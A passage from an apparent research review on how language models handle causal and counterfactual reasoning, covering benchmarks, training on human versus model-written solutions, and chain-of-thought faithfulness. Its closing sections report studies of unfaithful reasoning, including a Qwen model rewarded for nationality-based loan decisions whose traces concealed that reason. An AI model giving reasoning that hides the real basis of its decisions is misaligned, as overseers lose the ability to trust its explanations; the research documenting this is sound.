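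Suppose a lawn can get wet from rain or from a sprinkler. If the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain seem less likely. Psychologists call this *explaining away*. It is a simple form of abduction, since it infers a hidden cause from its effect.

The experiment left out details that determine how much less likely rain becomes. For example, rain and the sprinkler might each be present half the time, either one might wet the lawn 80% of the time, and something unmentioned might wet it 10% of the time. If the lawn is wet, the chance of rain would then be 89% with the sprinkler off and 54% with it on, a difference of 35 points. The students' answers differed by only about 10 points, while most models showed a much larger difference. Unlike most models, the students also tended to treat one cause as evidence about the other when they knew nothing about the effect, even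 though the instructions said the causes were independent.

Two other studies had similar results. In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025), 24 of 30 models explained away more than people did, though eight treated independent causes as related when they had to answer without reasoning first. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude explained away, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro did not.

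The students' answers may be more sensible than they look. If an unmentioned cause wets the lawn 50% of the time instead of 10%, the correct difference in the example falls to 12 points, close to the students' figure. Dettki, Wu and Rehder found that the students allowed for unmentioned causes more than most models did. Such causes don't justify treating independent causes as related, but real accidents have many of them. A model that assumes the stated rules are complete should do well on program puzzles, where they are complete, but could be overconfident about a crash.

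Models reproduce some human errors. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) gave models 1,000 medical scenarios with too little information to show that a treatment worked. Every tested model systematically judged treatments effective anyway, as people often do. Models and people may also find some of the same questions hard. According to *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on everyday questions helps predict how accurately people answer them.

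So models inherit only part of human judgement. This may be because their training text includes probability textbooks as well as people's intuitions, and later training may favour the textbook answer. But these studies all concern judgements about causes, so they don't show whether models share people's preference for undoing unusual events.

### Human solutions as training material

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on either people's solutions to maths and programming problems or solutions by a larger model, Gemma-2-27B. They sorted Gemma's solutions by whether the final answer was right, and also had Gemma paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail. The table shows the percentage of test problems each fine-tuned model solved.

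| Solutions copied | Maths, Gemma 2B | Maths, Gemma 9B | Programming, Gemma 2B | Programming, Llama 8B | Programming, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 17 | 30 | 22 | 40 | 28 |
| Human, paraphrased by the model | 20 | 37 | 28 | 45 | 46 |
| Model, right answers | 23 | 34 | 29 | 49 | 47 |
| Model, wrong answers | 19 | 32 | 26 | 43 | 45 |

Training on the human solutions gave the worst results in every column, worse even than training on solutions with wrong answers. On maths, the smaller Gemma model solved no more problems after this training than it had before, when it was given four worked examples in its prompt.

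The two-point gap on the maths test between copying human solutions and copying wrong answers is only ten problems out of 500, and each score is the best the model reached at any point in training. Chandra and colleagues report further tests that support the result for the smaller Gemma model. The gap was much larger on easier, grade-school maths, where that model solved 29% of problems after copying human solutions and 40% after copying wrong answers.

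A wrong answer often follows mostly good reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten with right answers and found four fundamentally flawed. In one of those four, Gemma had to count the ways to choose four courses, including English and at least one of two maths courses. It described two of the cases incorrectly but still reached the right total of nine.

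Training on solutions that were wrong throughout reduced accuracy. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma write solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas, then mixed these with solutions it had written that reached the right answer. With a quarter of the solutions flawed, the smaller Gemma model solved 18% of the maths problems, about the same as with human solutions. With half flawed it solved 14%, and with all of them flawed it solved 8%, below the 12% it solved before this training.

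Findings from other studies of corrupted traces conflict on how much content matters. Yu and colleagues describe one study in which disrupting the order of a trace's steps did more harm than corrupting their content, and another in which just ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. But *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) found that a Llama model did significantly worse when it trained only on traces with wrong answers. A model that can already reason may only need to be shown the format, but if it lacks a skill, it has to learn that skill from the content. Corrupted examples are therefore unlikely to teach a model to work back to a hidden fact if it rarely does so already.

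All the human material in *Shape of Thought* was finished solutions, so the poor results could come from what people left out. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning* tests this better because its participants wrote out their thought processes in detail. A model trained on their writing was still much less accurate than one trained on a reasoning model's traces. The paper suggests this was because the dataset was too small and the writers' styles too varied. The result suggests that asking people to include more steps isn't enough, but it doesn't show that human thought is poor training data in general.

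### Text the model might have written itself

Chandra and colleagues' main explanation is that model-written solutions are closer to what the student would have written. Before training, the smaller Gemma model's average loss was 0.86 on the human maths solutions and 0.57 on the larger model's correct ones, so it gave a typical token a probability of about 42% in the human text and 57% in the larger model's.

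The paraphrasing result supports this, since paraphrasing improved the scores while supposedly leaving the reasoning unchanged. *Hint Tuning* (2026) also found that models learned more from their own traces than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It argues that a stronger model's notation, level of abstraction and step size force the student to adapt its style and improve its ability at the same time.

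But closeness can't be the whole explanation. The completely flawed solutions had a starting loss of 0.59, almost the same as the correct ones, yet training on the flawed solutions lowered the score to 8%, while training on the correct ones raised it to 23%. Paraphrasing the human solutions reduced their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, only from 4.00 to 3.87, so the benefit may have come from clearer or more consistent wording. In the earlier comparison of teacher models, students learned to predict DeepSeek-R1's traces more accurately than gpt-oss's but learned less from them. Closeness probably helps most when the solutions being compared are about equally well reasoned.

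Text that is useful for training a model may also be hard for people to interpret. *Position* (2025), which argues against calling such text "thinking", reports that training on DeepSeek-R1's long, meandering traces produced the most accurate student models, but that people rated those traces the hardest to interpret.

This suggests that a model could copy a person's reasoning after another model has put it into familiar words, as in the experiments that used model-rewritten web pages. But the rewriting model can't restore a step that the person never wrote down unless it can work out the step itself. Selecting text close to what a model would already write could also remove the most useful examples. A model that usually guesses r will assign a low probability to a careful derivation of r because it doesn't yet reason that way.

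### Whether copied thought inherits human limits

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that a system that learns to think by copying people may also learn their mistakes. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People replaced these ideas by making predictions, acting and seeing what happened, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems need to do the same. They also expect that human language is not the most efficient way to think.

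DeepSeek similarly suggested in its 2025 paper on R1 that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores. The company trained one version, R1-Zero, by rewarding right answers, without first having it copy worked examples. R1-Zero's first-try accuracy on a maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with examples of more human-like reasoning.

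R1-Zero still built on thought copied from people, since its base model had learned from human text. One of Silver and Sutton's own examples, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, also started from about 100,000 human proofs. It then generated around 100 million more by practising with a program that checks proofs.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model can copy the way people overcome their own limits. Sceptics argue that a model trained on the diaries of a thousand people learning category theory, a branch of mathematics, would learn the subject and its common misconceptions, but not how to invent a new field. Others reply that people invent new fields, so a model that couldn't would be a poor imitation of people. Both sides are talking about learning over long periods, which is much harder than answering a single counterfactual question.

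Copying human reasoning seems to be a good enough starting point for program puzzles, because reward can correct bad habits the model picks up. Experience helps less with a real accident, because no one can rerun it. Crash tests can teach a model how quickly cars stop, which improves its predictions and may help it rule out some explanations. But if the surviving evidence fits several explanations, the model may still have to rely on what people find plausible.

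## How released models do on counterfactual questions

Released language models get about 90% of the questions right on some short counterfactual tests. They do much worse when a question contradicts something they learned in training, and they often skip steps in longer explanations of how events would have unfolded. The scores don't show how much of the skill came from copying people, because the models had been through several kinds of training before anyone tested them.

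Tests that go by the name "counterfactual" ask for quite different things:

| What the model has to do | Sample question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a stated change | Ziklo causes Blaf, and Blaf causes Trune. Would Trune occur if Ziklo didn't? | No |
| Infer a hidden fact | A web browser shows an error. What is a likely cause? | The Wi-Fi may be down |
| Override a belief | If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Italy |
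| Trace long consequences | What if smartphones had never caught on? | An explanation with several connected steps |

Only the browser question needs abduction, and it doesn't require reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. The program puzzles with a hidden number r require both steps, and most released models did far worse on them when they had to work out r themselves.

### Applying a stated change

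The CRASS test (2022) turned what-if sentences into questions with answers that people had checked. CLadder (2023) generates yes-or-no questions from causal graphs, supplies the probabilities needed to answer them, and covers all three of Pearl's levels. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 52.2% and GPT-4 scored 62.0% in the original CLadder study, where guessing would get about 50%.

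Reasoning models now regularly score above 90% on CLadder, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that these scores are weak evidence of causal reasoning because many of the questions can be answered without it. A typical question asks whether doing Y would make X more likely, and states how likely X is with and without Y. Comparing those two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, whatever the causal graph looks like. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the questions, and it got 87% right.

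They also deleted the background and the causal graph from the questions, which lowered the scores of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, making the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from almost always right to almost always wrong.

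Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models were trained on CLadder questions and learned the question generator's patterns. Four open models that probably hadn't been trained on CLadder scored between 52% and 64%. After fine-tuning on 16,000 questions with answers, all four scored above 94%. So a model can score very well on CLadder by copying, without learning much about causes.

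The results with the graphs deleted are weaker evidence than they seem, because if the graph rarely changes the answer, even a model that used it properly would lose little without it. Such good performance without the probabilities is harder to explain if the model was really calculating.

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with invented words and chains of five to nine events. The models tested dated from 2024 or earlier, and most did no better than guessing when asked directly. GPT-4o got 52.8% right this way, but 75.8% when the prompt told it to write out the causal graph and reason from it. With that prompt, 86% of the models' errors were in working out the consequences, and a few were in misreading the graph or contradicting their own result.

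Two papers from 2026 report very different scores for current models on CounterBench. Clarke and colleagues put frontier models at 48.6% to 52.2%, which is chance level. Wang, Du and colleagues, in *The Illusion of What If*, report 76.7% to 85.7% for six frontier models. The earlier GPT-4o results suggest the gap may arise because the models worked through the steps in one study but not the other. Until someone tests the same models with both set-ups, it's unclear how well they answer these questions. The six models in *The Illusion of What If* also scored between 89.7% and 93.0% on IfQA, an older test that asks for facts under an imagined premise.

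### Inferring hidden facts

The browser example comes from *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey that divides abduction into thinking of possible explanations and choosing the best one. Thinking of explanations seems to be harder for models. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 27 existing datasets. On one dataset about everyday causes, the models chose exactly the right explanations 74.7% of the time on average, but wrote an acceptable explanation only 47.5% of the time. The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because another model judged the written explanations against a reference and could have rejected good alternatives.

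The models tested included Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in September 2026. With step-by-step reasoning, it diagnosed about 61% of patients correctly from published case reports, compared with 66% for GPT-5.6-Luna.

Step-by-step reasoning helped when the explanation followed from a chain of evidence, but it often hurt when the model had to come up with an explanation freely. Accuracy was highest for short reasoning traces and fell as they got longer. For two of the three models in this analysis, it fell below the accuracy of answering directly. The length of the traces may not cause the drop, since a model may write more when it is stuck.

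In one of the tasks, the model has to name the group behind a cyberattack. It receives 15 to 25 clues over four to six turns and gives its best guess after each turn. The models rarely changed their first guess.

That is a bad sign for counterfactual reasoning, because a wrong guess about a hidden fact makes every conclusion based on it unreliable. It also resembles self-delusion, in which an imitator treats its own earlier moves as evidence, although the experiment didn't test whether self-delusion was the cause. Salimi and colleagues turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning for the task, so the models might revise their guesses more often in normal use.

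### Overriding what the model believes

The question about Paris comes from *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025). To answer it, a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It will get the answer wrong if it ignores the premise or discards everything about the real Paris.

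GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each question began with a premise that the model had to accept.

| Premise | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fits what the model knows: heavy rain causes flooding | Does heavy rain damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds something new: heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | Does heavy rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
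| Contradicts what the model knows: heavy rain makes deserts expand | Does heavy rain help cacti grow? | About 50% |

Both models also did well when the premise was irrelevant to the question. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples with written reasoning, which is a small test of copying. Accuracy rose to about 90% when the premise added something new, but it hardly improved when the premise contradicted the model's knowledge.

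Some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable answers. A person could accept that heavy rain makes deserts expand and still think that so much water would rot a cactus. The prompt doesn't specify which ordinary facts still hold, and the paper reports no human scores to show how people interpret it.

Logic puzzles avoid this ambiguity because the conclusion either follows from the premises or doesn't. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on six sets of reasoning problems, including a new set built from statements such as "all cats are siameses". The models got 72% right when the conclusion agreed with their knowledge and 58% when it didn't, even though they were instructed to ignore whether statements were true. The gap was small for simple if-then arguments but exceeded 30 points for some arguments with negation. Adding steps to the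 argument made little difference.

Joishy and colleagues halved the gap by changing the prompt to ask first whether the conclusion was believable and then whether it followed. This suggests that the models could often do the logic but didn't keep it separate from the conclusion's believability. People make the same kind of error, which psychologists call belief bias, so copying could be part of the explanation, but a model that had simply stored a lot of facts might make it too. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

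Real events can also contradict common sense. When daycare centres began fining parents who picked up their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 findings from published policy research, some surprising and some not. It used five kinds of prompt and repeated each ten times, which produced 8,000 answers.

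In 26 of the cases, the model had to say whether the policy increased something, decreased it or made no significant difference. Asking it to think step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 points on obvious findings but by only 13.8 points on counterintuitive ones. The paper attributes this to reasoning that starts from the intuitive answer and only partly corrects it. The models got the daycare case right just 39% of the time. Taking the most common of ten answers barely improved accuracy on the counterintuitive cases, so the models were repeating the same mistakes.

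The contrast is based on 13 obvious cases and eight counterintuitive ones. The paper's only author labeled them, and the three people who checked the labels agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaged over all the prompts, the models did about as well on the counterintuitive cases (69.0% correct) as on the obvious ones (68.2%). GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of the counterintuitive cases right.

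The study deliberately used findings prominent enough to be in the training data. Models did no better on heavily cited research, which He takes as evidence that they weren't just reciting it. But citation counts only roughly reflect how often a finding appears in ordinary text, and all 40 findings were fairly well known. The questions also concern average effects, so by Pearl's definitions they are interventional rather than counterfactual. Someone could know that fines increased lateness but not whether a particular parent would have come on time if there had been no fine.

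### Tracing long consequences

To build WhatIfBench, Wang and colleagues collected 611 candidate questions from sites such as Quora, AlternateHistory and xkcd's What If. They kept 220 that had a clear premise and needed an explanation with several steps. Of these, 113 concern science and technology, 79 history and society, and 28 both.

The questions have no single right answer, so the test scores the explanation. Another language model, GPT-5.4, splits each answer into short claims and draws arrows between them to make a graph. In an answer about a world without smartphones, an arrow might run from "fewer people carried a camera" to "fewer people shared photos". GPT-5.4 labels each arrow with a relation, such as cause, result or contrast, and then gives the answer two scores:

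- The *process metric* is the percentage of causal arrows that the answer itself clearly supports.
- The *rubric metric* averages marks from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as keeping to the premise and explaining the main mechanisms.

The final score is the average of the two. Suppose an answer contains 12 causal arrows and the judge accepts nine, for a process score of 75. If its marks on five criteria are 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5, its rubric score is 50, and its final score is 62.5. These are the overall results:

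| Model | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

All six models did worse on questions about history and society than on those about science and technology. That may be because physical laws limit what could happen, while historians can argue for very different outcomes.

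Wang and colleagues also looked at the faults in answers with a final score below 60. The next table gives the percentage of these answers with each fault. One answer can have several faults. The percentages leave out higher-scoring answers, so they don't show how often a model fails overall.

| Model | Gap in the causal steps | Broken chain of consequences | Drifts from the premise | Too little mechanism | Misses the question's criteria |
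|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.3 | 42.0 | 14.5 | 18.8 | 15.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.6 | 41.3 | 30.3 | 34.9 | 27.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 61.9 | 47.0 | 38.8 | 47.8 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.3 | 37.0 | 35.5 | 29.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.9 | 55.3 | 38.8 | 57.2 | 44.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.5 | 48.7 | 38.6 | 48.1 | 46.8 |

Missing causal steps were the most common fault for every model. People also leave out steps when they write, so a model could have copied this habit. But the test can't show whether the model had worked out the missing steps.

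GPT-5.5's score of 64.62 is not the percentage of questions it answered correctly. For the process metric, the judge checks whether an answer supports its own causal claims, and is told not to rely on outside knowledge. An answer could therefore get full process marks for a clearly explained chain of false causes. The rubric penalises factual errors, but it can also require content that the question doesn't. One question was what would have happened if American women had flown combat missions in the Second World War. The sample answer lost marks for not explaining how the policy might have come about and for not mentioning Soviet women pilots.

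The benchmark has no human baseline, so we don't know whether a well-read person would score 90 or 50. People checked the graphs and scored some of the models' answers, but the benchmark didn't score any answers written by people.

The judge seems fairly reliable. Its final scores had a correlation of 0.83 with people's scores, compared with 0.94 between one person's scores and another's. Replacing the judge with Claude Sonnet 5 changed the scores by 0.63 points on average and left the ranking the same, so GPT-5.5 didn't rank first just because a related model was judging.

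It's less clear that the test measures counterfactual reasoning in particular. The six models ranked in almost the same order as on a general index of AI ability, with a correlation of 0.94, so a good score may mostly reflect broad knowledge and thorough writing. A prompt that told GPT-5.5 to follow a causal reasoning procedure raised its final score by only 2.6 points.

### Which stage of training supplied the skill

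A model like GPT-5.5 has almost certainly been trained with SFT, RLHF and RLVR as well as pretraining, and any of these stages could have raised its WhatIfBench score. Human feedback might have raised the score just by making the model's answers more thorough, because the rubric rewards more complete answers.

Testing the same model before and after RLHF would help separate these effects, but the scores above come mainly from finished models. A base model only continues text, so it could fail the test even if it has the skill. Giving it a few worked examples in the prompt would make the comparison fairer.

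Comparing older models with newer ones is a poor way to learn how human feedback affects counterfactual reasoning. In a *CausalT5k* (2026) test of judging counterfactual claims, GPT-4 Turbo got 71.5% right, while the much newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 59.5% and 56.0%. GPT-5.2 often called a claim "conditional", meaning that it depended on further information, when the case already settled it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) showed a more extreme version of this on 100 claims. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time and rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, while GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75%.

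GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 differ in much more than their human feedback, so comparing them doesn't show that RLHF caused the hedging, though it may have contributed because human raters may prefer cautious answers. The low scores also don't show that GPT-5.2 is worse at reasoning about alternatives, since a model can work out what would have happened and still give a hedged answer.

Yamin and colleagues similarly suggest that training with human feedback rewards models for sticking to known facts, which makes it harder for them to accept premises that contradict their knowledge. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing a model before and after RLHF. They also cite earlier work in which instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, often made models rely less on information in the prompt. Copying example answers could therefore cause some of the problem before any reward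 is involved.

To study the problem without RLHF, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented facts. The models first learned to combine pairs of facts, much as someone might use a landmark's city to work out its country. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions with a false premise. The models soon learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned, but they never learned to ignore irrelevant premises. A similar mistake would be answering "Canada" when asked where the Eiffel Tower would be if New York were in Canada.

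The small models followed the premise too readily, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-5 tended to rely too much on what they had learned in training. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to the factual training that commercial models receive. The two groups also differed in size, training text and the questions they answered, so the comparison can't show that RLHF was responsible.

The timing of the examples made a large difference. When the researchers mixed the false-premise questions into pretraining, accuracy approached 100% even on the type of question that was hardest for the models. These models learned only by predicting text, so a model can learn to apply a false premise selectively without any reward. But the training examples were uniform and always correct, and none required abduction. What-if passages in ordinary writing are much less regular, and many never state the facts the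 writer kept fixed.

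## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model could write convincing counterfactual reasoning while getting its answers from a shortcut, such as always concluding that a crash was avoidable. A test that scores only the answers can't detect this if the shortcut gives correct answers to the test questions.

An arithmetic experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows how a model would fail if its written reasoning didn't produce its answers. The training questions came with hints, 75% of which were right. A model could score about 75% by following the hints without doing any arithmetic, but it would get a question wrong whenever the hint was wrong.

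Unfaithful reasoning before reward training may also predict poor generalisation. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the models that failed to generalise from scarce or noisy rewards had less faithful reasoning before that training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on thinking traces made a small Llama model's reasoning more faithful and restored its generalisation. The fine-tuning may have improved other things too, so this doesn't prove that the model generalised better because its reasoning was more faithful.

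### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

The usual test is to alter the trace. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) states that if a model depends on its steps, changing a step that should affect the solution should change the answer in a predictable way. In the puzzle with the hidden number r, suppose the model writes "the output was 23, so r must have been 3" and answers −7. An experimenter changes the 3 to a 4 and lets the model continue. If the model uses that sentence, it should now answer 4 − 10 = −6. If it still answers −7 without comment, the sentence probably had little effect on the answer.

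Researchers alter traces in several ways. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that cut Claude models' traces short, added mistakes to them or paraphrased them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the whole trace with "..." or added a mistake that implied the opposite answer. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) edited checklists and similar structures where the correct new answer was known in advance, like the −6 above. That makes the test stricter, because a model doesn't pass by changing its answer at random.

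The results depend a lot on which part of the trace the experimenter changes. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model worked solutions that ended by stating the answer. The model got 95% of the problems right when the steps were wrong but the final line was right, and 40% when the steps were right but the final line was wrong. An experimenter who corrupts the steps but leaves the last line alone may only be measuring whether the model can copy that line.

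Even within one trace, some steps matter more than others. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) corrupted 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition maths problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the corrupted numbers came before the model had settled on an answer, and in 95% when they came after.

### How training affects the link

An influential early study suggested that human feedback weakens the link between a model's steps and its answer. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, tested twelve models by pairing questions with reasoning written for a different question. For example, they asked whether Poseidon was similar to the god Vulcan, but supplied reasoning about Poseidon and Neptune, who are both gods of the sea. They measured two effects:

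$$\text{indirect} = \text{Acc}(X_0,R_0)-\text{Acc}(X_0,R_1), \qquad \text{direct} = \text{Acc}(X_0,R_0)-\text{Acc}(X_1,R_0)$$

Here $X_0$ and $R_0$ are the original question and its reasoning, $X_1$ and $R_1$ are the changed versions, and Acc is accuracy. A large indirect effect means the model relies on the reasoning, while a large direct effect means it responds to the question regardless of the reasoning.

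Paul and colleagues conclude that reasoning had a stronger effect on the answer in instruction-tuned models than in models trained with RLHF. They report that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when it received altered reasoning. The table gives some of the indirect effects, in percentage points, for reasoning that GPT-4 wrote.

| Model | Paul and colleagues' label | General knowledge | School maths |
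|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Text prediction only | 24.5 | 27.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | RLHF | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| ChatGPT | RLHF | 2.6 | 57.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | Instruction-tuned | 31.6 | 35.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | Both | 26.1 | 62.6 |

The results for the two LLaMA models fit the conclusion well, but the maths results don't. ChatGPT relied on the steps more than Mistral-Instruct did, and the largest effect was in a model with both kinds of training. The models also differ in many ways besides their use of human feedback.

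Another reason GPT-4's 30% is hard to interpret is that, on maths problems, it often treated the altered steps as mistakes and went on to write correct ones. A good student would do the same with someone else's faulty working, so this doesn't show that GPT-4 ignores its own reasoning.

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also found that RLHF weakened the link between the written reasoning and the answer, but it found that SFT weakened the link too, so the early studies disagree about the effect of copying.

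In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tried to separate stated corrections from silent ones. They planted a flawed argument at the start of a model's thinking and let the model continue. An output counted as faithful only if the planted argument changed the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer, and the output's reasoning and answer agreed or it identified the flaw that led to the change between them. Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of outputs failed. Most failures were inconsistencies, such as when a model followed the flawed argument in its reasoning and then gave the right answer with no explanation.

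The comparison of training stages is the most relevant part. The table gives the percentage of faithful outputs for two families of 7-billion-parameter models.

| Training | MiMo | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| SFT | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reward only | 58.7 | Not tested |
| SFT, then reward | 46.3 | 50.9 |

Training models to copy reasoning traces roughly preserved faithfulness, but subsequent reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) lowered it by more than 10 points in both model families. Because RLVR doesn't use human feedback, the result doesn't carry over directly to models trained that way. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to RLVR mostly scoring the final answer and the format, so a model isn't penalized when its reasoning and answer disagree.

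Their definition may exaggerate the decline. A model that openly rejects the planted argument and returns to its original conclusion fails the test, because the argument didn't change its answer. If reward makes models better at spotting errors, some of the drop in score could come from that improvement.

### Right answers with invalid steps

Thousands of traces written in ordinary language are hard to check. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by using iGSM, a set of artificial school maths problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. They trained small models from scratch on problems with correct solutions that contained no unnecessary steps.

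In one problem, the task is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). There are three more manatees in the marsh than ilea in each manatee, so there are 21 manatees. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees, which is also 21. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which becomes 14.

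The program checks that a trace defines each quantity before using it, uses the right quantities in each step, does the arithmetic correctly and ends with the quantity in the question. Suppose a step should add the number of salivary glands to the number of ilea, but adds the number of manatees instead. There are 21 manatees and 21 salivary glands, so the answer is still right, but the step is invalid. If a counterfactual question gave each manatee five salivary glands, the faulty step would still add 21 and give the wrong answer.

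Training used problems with up to 15 operations, and the test included longer ones.

| Operations | Right answers | Share of right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, about half of these invalid traces contained no error that a reader could find without rereading the problem. The model had learned by copying only valid solutions and had no reward for hiding anything. A right answer with a plausible trace is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning on unfamiliar problems, and evidence of transfer has to come from those problems.

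Models trained on iGSM normally calculate only the quantities they need, which looks like planning. In training, the question always asked for the last quantity in the chain, so Puduppully and colleagues also tested what happened when it asked for a different one. The share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on problems with 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant facts. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question. The model had partly learned to work towards the end of the chain, although it still left out unnecessary steps in most cases.

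### When a bad trace still helps

A model that writes an invalid or unfaithful reasoning trace may still be reasoning. It may calculate correctly inside the network and write the steps down badly, or it may use the text in a way that people can't follow. Puduppully and colleagues say that they didn't measure faithfulness.

Their other experiments support this more generous reading. They shuffled the words and numbers in the first 30% of the sentences in each training solution. The model learned to write a similar jumble followed by normal sentences, and none of its traces passed the check. Yet it solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no trace. At 20 operations, the figures were 44% and 18%.

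Extra text alone doesn't explain the benefit. Models that learned from solutions to unrelated problems solved only 20% of problems with 15 operations, slightly fewer than the model without traces. When the researchers jumbled half of the sentences in the traces, the advantage disappeared on problems with 20 operations, even though the text still contained the right numbers and the later sentences were intact.

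So a trace can be useful without being a valid argument, which fits the earlier finding that small models can learn from solutions with wrong answers. Training with reward can also repair much of the damage from bad examples. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) reports that a small model that had copied corrupted maths solutions recovered to about 60% accuracy.

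This weakens the case for either dismissing a skill because its trace is unfaithful or trusting it because its trace looks good. In the program puzzles, for example, the models trained with RLVR got high ratings for planning, but those ratings were based on what the models wrote, and the models may have found r in some other way. Tests on new kinds of problem are better evidence of the skill.

### Traces that let a reader predict the model

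Even a trace that produces the answer can be misleading. In the preliminary study *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for approving loans to all Canadians and rejecting all Americans. The model learned to do this about 99.5% of the time, but its traces never gave nationality as a reason. The model described a yearly shortfall of $1,090 as minor for a Canadian and as a serious risk for an otherwise identical American.

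The researchers then changed the nationality in the prompt but kept the original trace. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the decision mostly depended on the trace. But someone who read the Canadian's trace would wrongly expect the American to get the loan too.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write traces that support this kind of prediction. The method has five steps:

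1. Make two versions of a question. In one setting, the original includes a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the other version leaves it out. In a second setting, a language model writes a related question, for instance by changing "most" to "least".
2. Have the model answer both versions.
3. Show a second model, the simulator, the original question with its trace and answer. If the simulator correctly predicts the answer to the other version, the trace counts as faithful.
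4. Have the model rewrite its unfaithful traces, with up to ten attempts each, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to make faithful traces more likely and unfaithful ones less likely, with weights that depend on whether the trace helped or misled the simulator.

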